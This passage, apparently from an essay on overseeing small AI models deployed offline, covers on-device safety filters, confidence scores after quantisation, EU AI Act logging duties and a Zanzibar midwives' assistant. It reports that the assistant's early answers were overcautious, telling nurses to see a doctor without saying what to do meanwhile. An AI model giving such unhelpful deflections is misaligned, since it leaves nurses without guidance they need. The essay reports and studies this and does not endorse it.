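None of the six models caught the prompts about lack of emotional support or failure to understand the context. Eight prompts are too few for a reliable score. The best model scored 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 97%. Hewitt and colleagues also included no safe prompts, so the test couldn't measure how many ordinary questions each model would block.

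### Whether confidence can choose what a person reads

Having people review just the low-confidence outputs of a small model on a phone would work only if the model still assigned low confidence to a large share of its errors after compression.

Rane found that in the image models that kept their accuracy after compression, the decisions that flipped were mostly those on which the original model had been least certain. In one model, 84% of the flips fell in the tenth of images with the narrowest margins between the two leading answers. This pattern was much weaker in the two mobile networks, where compression did the most damage. The margins also came from the original model, which isn't on the phone. Predicting which answers compression will change is also different from predicting which answers are wrong, because both versions can be confidently wrong about the same image.

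Compression can also change a model's confidence scores. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites work by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit quantisation lowered models' confidence in the correct answer, especially where it was already low. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that quantisation can shift the scores of models that answer questions about pictures, even when most answers stay the same. In their example, 265 of 9,000 answers changed, while the scores behind the answers moved towards those the model gave for an average image. A developer who sends every answer below 80% confidence to a person would therefore need to set that threshold again after compression.

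*One Model, Two Precisions* explores a different signal, disagreement between two quantised copies of a model on a given question. This might be a useful warning, but agreement between the copies would offer little reassurance, just as it does between two label-reading apps built on similar models.

For the midwives' assistant, Ren tested how well a search score could separate relevant guideline passages from irrelevant ones. Given one of each, the score ranked the relevant passage higher 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A strict cut-off would have discarded about three quarters of the most useful passages, and most of the passages it kept would still have been less useful ones. In a separate test with another model, the score could not predict at all whether adding the passages would improve an answer. Ren suggests that a usable signal would have to come from the model that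 writes the answer, but has not built one.

None of these results shows that a clinic can safely use a small model's confidence to choose which answers a person reads. The clinic would do better to choose answers by hazard, for example by including every answer about a newborn's dose, and to add a random sample.

### What is lost and gained on the device

When a model runs on a server, its operator can log every output, queue doubtful ones for reviewers, and run the same software on hardware it chose. If the model runs on thousands of phones instead, the developer has none of these abilities by default and may not know which version each person is using.

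Faults also take longer to correct on devices than on a server, where a repair can take effect within minutes. Suppose 500 clinic tablets each connect to the internet once a fortnight, on different days, and the developer finishes a repair today. The repair will take an average of seven days to reach a tablet. If the fault causes one wrong answer per tablet per week, nurses will receive about 500 more wrong answers before all the tablets are repaired.

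The Zanzibar assistant runs on the device so that nurses can use it without a signal. Connections at clinics there are unreliable, and mobile data is expensive. Patients also gain privacy, since no question about them leaves the tablet. Someone may be willing to ask about an infection or an unwanted pregnancy only if the question isn't sent to a company.

A device can also keep the same version for as long as its owner likes, so a user who has learned that her app misreads curved labels doesn't have to relearn its weaknesses after an update she didn't notice. A device often has a single job, such as detecting a kerb in front of a wheelchair, so its maker can test it much more fully than an assistant that accepts any question. Many phone apps lack these benefits because they update themselves and answer questions about anything.

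### Logs and monitoring under the AI Act

The EU AI Act does not exempt high-risk systems that work offline. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must be useful for identifying risks and for monitoring the system after sale. But the article sets no storage location, so a phone or tablet can keep its own log without sending anything to the maker.

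Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. A clinic that owns the tablet controls the log, even if the maker never sees it, so the clinic would have to keep it. If a patient runs a high-risk app on her own phone, the maker may have no control over the log. The patient has no duty to keep it either, because the Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. There may then be nobody who is obliged to keep the record needed to explain a wrong dose.

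The monitoring duty is harder to avoid. Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources. The provider could meet this duty without uploading every conversation, for example by visiting a sample of clinics, paying a group of users to share their logs, or collecting counts of crashes and corrections that contain no patient's words. A provider that only said it receives no data would struggle to show that it was monitoring the system.

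A clinic that uses a high-risk system must monitor it according to the maker's instructions and tell the maker about risks it finds. For an offline assistant, the instructions should therefore explain how to open the log, how many answers to check and where to report problems.

These duties start on the same dates as the Act's other high-risk requirements. They don't cover a product used only in Zanzibar, and a general app that reads labels may not be high-risk. Where they apply, EU data protection law limits what the clinic and the maker can do with a log of patients' questions, because the log is health data.

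### The midwives' assistant in Zanzibar

Most women in Zanzibar give birth in government facilities, which are often understaffed. The nurses there often lack midwifery training to international standards, and the guidelines they need are long and hard to look up without a reliable connection. Ren's assistant, MAM-AI, runs on an Android device and stores 87 guideline documents, divided into 63,650 passages. When a nurse types a question, the app finds the three closest passages and gives them to the model, which writes an answer and cites its sources.

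Ren had to choose between two models of about the same size. An AI judge compared their answers to the 312 Kenyan cases with facts that physicians had listed, and rated how much harm each answer could do. With the instructions that Ren eventually chose for the app, the results were:

| | Gemma 4 E4B (chosen) | Gemma 3n E4B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of key facts included | 28% | 35% |
| Potentially harmful answers | 15.7% | 31.4% |
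| Dangerous answers | 1 of 312 | 11 of 312 |

The rejected model was more helpful, but some of its errors could have killed a patient. For a jaundiced newborn with an infection, it recommended ceftriaxone, an antibiotic that can cause brain damage in such babies. For syphilis, it recommended about a tenth of the correct dose of penicillin. Under two other sets of instructions, the rejected model gave 4 and 15 dangerous answers, while the chosen model gave none. Ren gave up some helpfulness for safety, which seems right for nurses who may have no doctor nearby.

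The chosen model's answers were too cautious at first. In about a third of cases, they advised nurses to see a doctor without explaining what to do in the meantime. New instructions cut this to 3% and doubled the share of key facts included in the answers, while the share of potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%.

That 15.7% is the most relevant figure for human review. It amounts to about 49 of the 312 answers, and Ren's definition of "potentially harmful" includes errors that a user could often catch, so the app's safety depends partly on nurses catching them. If nurses caught 70% of the 49, about 15 potentially harmful answers would remain, or nearly 5% of the total. Nobody has measured what share nurses actually catch, because a funding delay prevented the planned field study.

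The citations give a nurse something to check, which most users of a phone assistant don't have. But she is unlikely to notice what the passages leave out. When Ren asked about a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the app named several suitable drugs. When Ren asked the same question using the medical term "hyperemesis gravidarum", the search found weaker passages, including a student exercise, and the answer named no drugs. A nurse who saw only the second answer would have no sign that the guidelines contained a better one.

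Clinicians haven't verified the results either. A second AI model examined the one answer that the judge had called dangerous and concluded that it was standard first aid for choking. Ren says he lacks the clinical expertise to confirm this and leaves it for clinicians to check. Even if none of the 312 answers was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as about 1%, and higher if the judge missed some.

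Ren calls the assistant a research prototype and says that it needs clinician verification and a field study, among other things, before clinics can use it. It would also have to work in Swahili, since the current version works only in English, and on cheaper devices than the one tablet he tested. Ren wants people to evaluate the assistant before its release but doesn't require anyone to approve each answer afterwards. That makes sense for an offline tool, because a nurse treating a haemorrhage can't wait for a reviewer.

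The missing clinical check would take one clinician only 26 hours, at five minutes for each of the 312 answers. In *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 150 answers from a similar assistant, designed for places such as rural Nigeria, and 147 met their standard. The 95% confidence interval for the share that fell short is roughly 0.4% to 6%. The organisation that built the assistant also ran the study and wrote the questions, so an independent test would be more convincing.

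Okenla and colleagues also compared 74 pairs of answers written with and without guideline passages. The passages improved 11 answers and made four worse. Clinicians need to review the answers as well as the library, because approved text can still lead to a bad answer if the app retrieves it for the wrong question.

### Remedies when nobody is watching

No single remedy replaces a reviewer who sees outputs as they appear, and each one below needs something a small developer or clinic may not have.

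| Remedy | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test the exact shipped version on each type of chip | The devices people really use, and a fixed set of test questions | Questions that nobody thought to include |
| Restrict the task | A clear list of permitted uses, and a way to enforce it | Errors within the permitted uses |
| Run a filter on the device | Spare memory and time, and tests with both safe and unsafe examples | Wrong answers to reasonable questions |
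| Store outputs for later review | Secure storage, permission to read them, and a reviewer | Harm that happens before the review |
| Escalate to a person or a larger model | A connection, someone on duty, and a rule for when to call | Cases that the rule doesn't select |
| Collect error reports with consent | A simple way to report, and staff who investigate | Errors that users don't notice |

Testing the shipped version means testing the compressed file together with its instructions, search system and hardware. Ren ran most tests on a computer cluster, then repeated some of the questions on the tablet, where the results were slightly better. This is a sensible way to save time, but it covered only one device. The parts around the model also need testing because they can affect safety. One set of Ren's instructions improved a very large model but increased the rejected small model's dangerous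 answers from 4 to 15.

Restricting the task, where possible, is the most reliable remedy. Clinicians could write and approve fixed instructions for emergencies such as severe bleeding, and the app could show these to the nurse word for word, even without a signal, instead of generating an answer. Ren cites a trial in Ethiopia in which an offline app with fixed text and videos more than doubled birth attendants' skills in managing severe bleeding after birth. A generative assistant should be shown to do better than such a library on the questions the library can cover.

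Filters are fast if their task is simple. The one that Nakka and colleagues built takes about 0.135 seconds on a phone and cut unsafe responses by at least 87% on average. After a cut of that size, a model that had answered 80% of harmful requests would still answer about 10% of them. The filter also checks only the request, so it would let through a midwife's reasonable question about penicillin even if the model then gave a tenth of the correct dose.

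A filter that can interpret health care content may be too slow. The best model in Hewitt's test took an average of 34 seconds per prompt on a laptop processor. The midwives' assistant already takes about 43 seconds to answer on the tablet's main processor, and Ren's limit is a minute. The two machines differ, but adding such a filter would probably push the total time past that limit.

Stored outputs take up little space. If a tablet answers 100 questions a day and each record takes 2 kilobytes, a year's records total 73 megabytes, about 2% of the size of the model file. The bigger problem is who may read them. A supervisor who visits each month could review a random sample on the tablet itself, so that no patient's details leave the clinic. If she finds a dangerous answer, the log should identify the case well enough for the nurse to contact the patient. Okenla's assistant can synchronise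 when its connection returns, so a clinic could also upload the sample if patients and the law allow it.

Escalation is harder because the clinics that most need an offline model are often unable to call anyone. A larger model on a server would help with some questions, since models of around 30 billion parameters gave roughly half as many harmful answers in Ren's tests. But the app would lose its privacy advantage whenever it sent a question to the server. A telephone call to a senior midwife may need less signal, and she can ask about things the nurse didn't type. When the nurse should call should again depend on the hazard. If the call fails, the nurse still needs the approved emergency instructions on the screen.

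Error reports help developers find problems but can't measure how common they are. Suppose an app gives 1,000 wrong answers, and users notice 200 of them and report 50. If an update makes the mistakes harder to notice, the number of reports will fall even though the app has become more dangerous. Reporting can also compromise privacy. If an app misreads a blind woman's prescription label, she may have to share a photograph showing her name and medication to report the error. The app should show or read out exactly what it will send and let her refuse without losing access.

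Updates need the same care as the first release. A developer could send each new version to a few clinics, compare its answers with the old version's, and keep the old version on the tablet so that staff can go back to it offline. The log should record which version gave each answer. Otherwise a supervisor who finds mistakes in January can't tell whether the February update fixed them.

### Are small, fixed models easier to assure?

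A small, fixed model on a device is arguably easier to assure than a large one on a server. Evidence about a model remains relevant as long as the model stays the same, but a supplier can change an online model after a customer has tested it. A narrow task also has fewer ways to go wrong.

A wheelchair's model might have to decide whether there is a drop ahead. The maker chooses the camera and chip, freezes the software, and tests the model on 3,000 pictures of kerbs and steps. If the model detects all of them, its true miss rate in similar places is probably below about 0.1%. If the maker later switches to a different chip, it can rerun the test automatically because it already knows the right answer for each picture. Even if the new chip changed 4% of the decisions, as in Shin's comparison, the maker would see which ones had changed and whether they were wrong.

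The midwives' assistant is also small, and its developer can keep its version and its library of guidelines unchanged. But nurses can ask it anything about pregnancy and birth, in any words, and a person has to judge whether each answer is safe. Moving it to another chip could require a clinician to spend another 26 hours reviewing the 312 test cases, or somewhat less if she read only the answers that had changed. Engineers call a model with 4 billion parameters small, but it is still far too large for anyone to inspect each parameter.

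The advantages in the wheelchair example come mostly from the narrow task, the fixed version and the maker's control of the hardware, none of which requires a small model. A company could also keep a large model unchanged on a server, restrict it to one task and log every output. In Ren's tests, larger models were safer, up to about 30 billion parameters. Small size is therefore not evidence of safety, though a small model can still be the better choice if the connection is unreliable or privacy matters more.

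Keeping a model fixed also preserves its mistakes. Ren found 16 cases in which the guidelines in the library contradicted each other. For example, in one World Health Organization document, active labour starts when the cervix has opened to 4 centimetres, and in another it starts at 5. If clinicians settle on one figure next year, a tablet that never updates will keep offering both. The developer therefore has to decide in advance how long a version may stay in use, and what the app should do if that period ends when the clinic has been offline for months.
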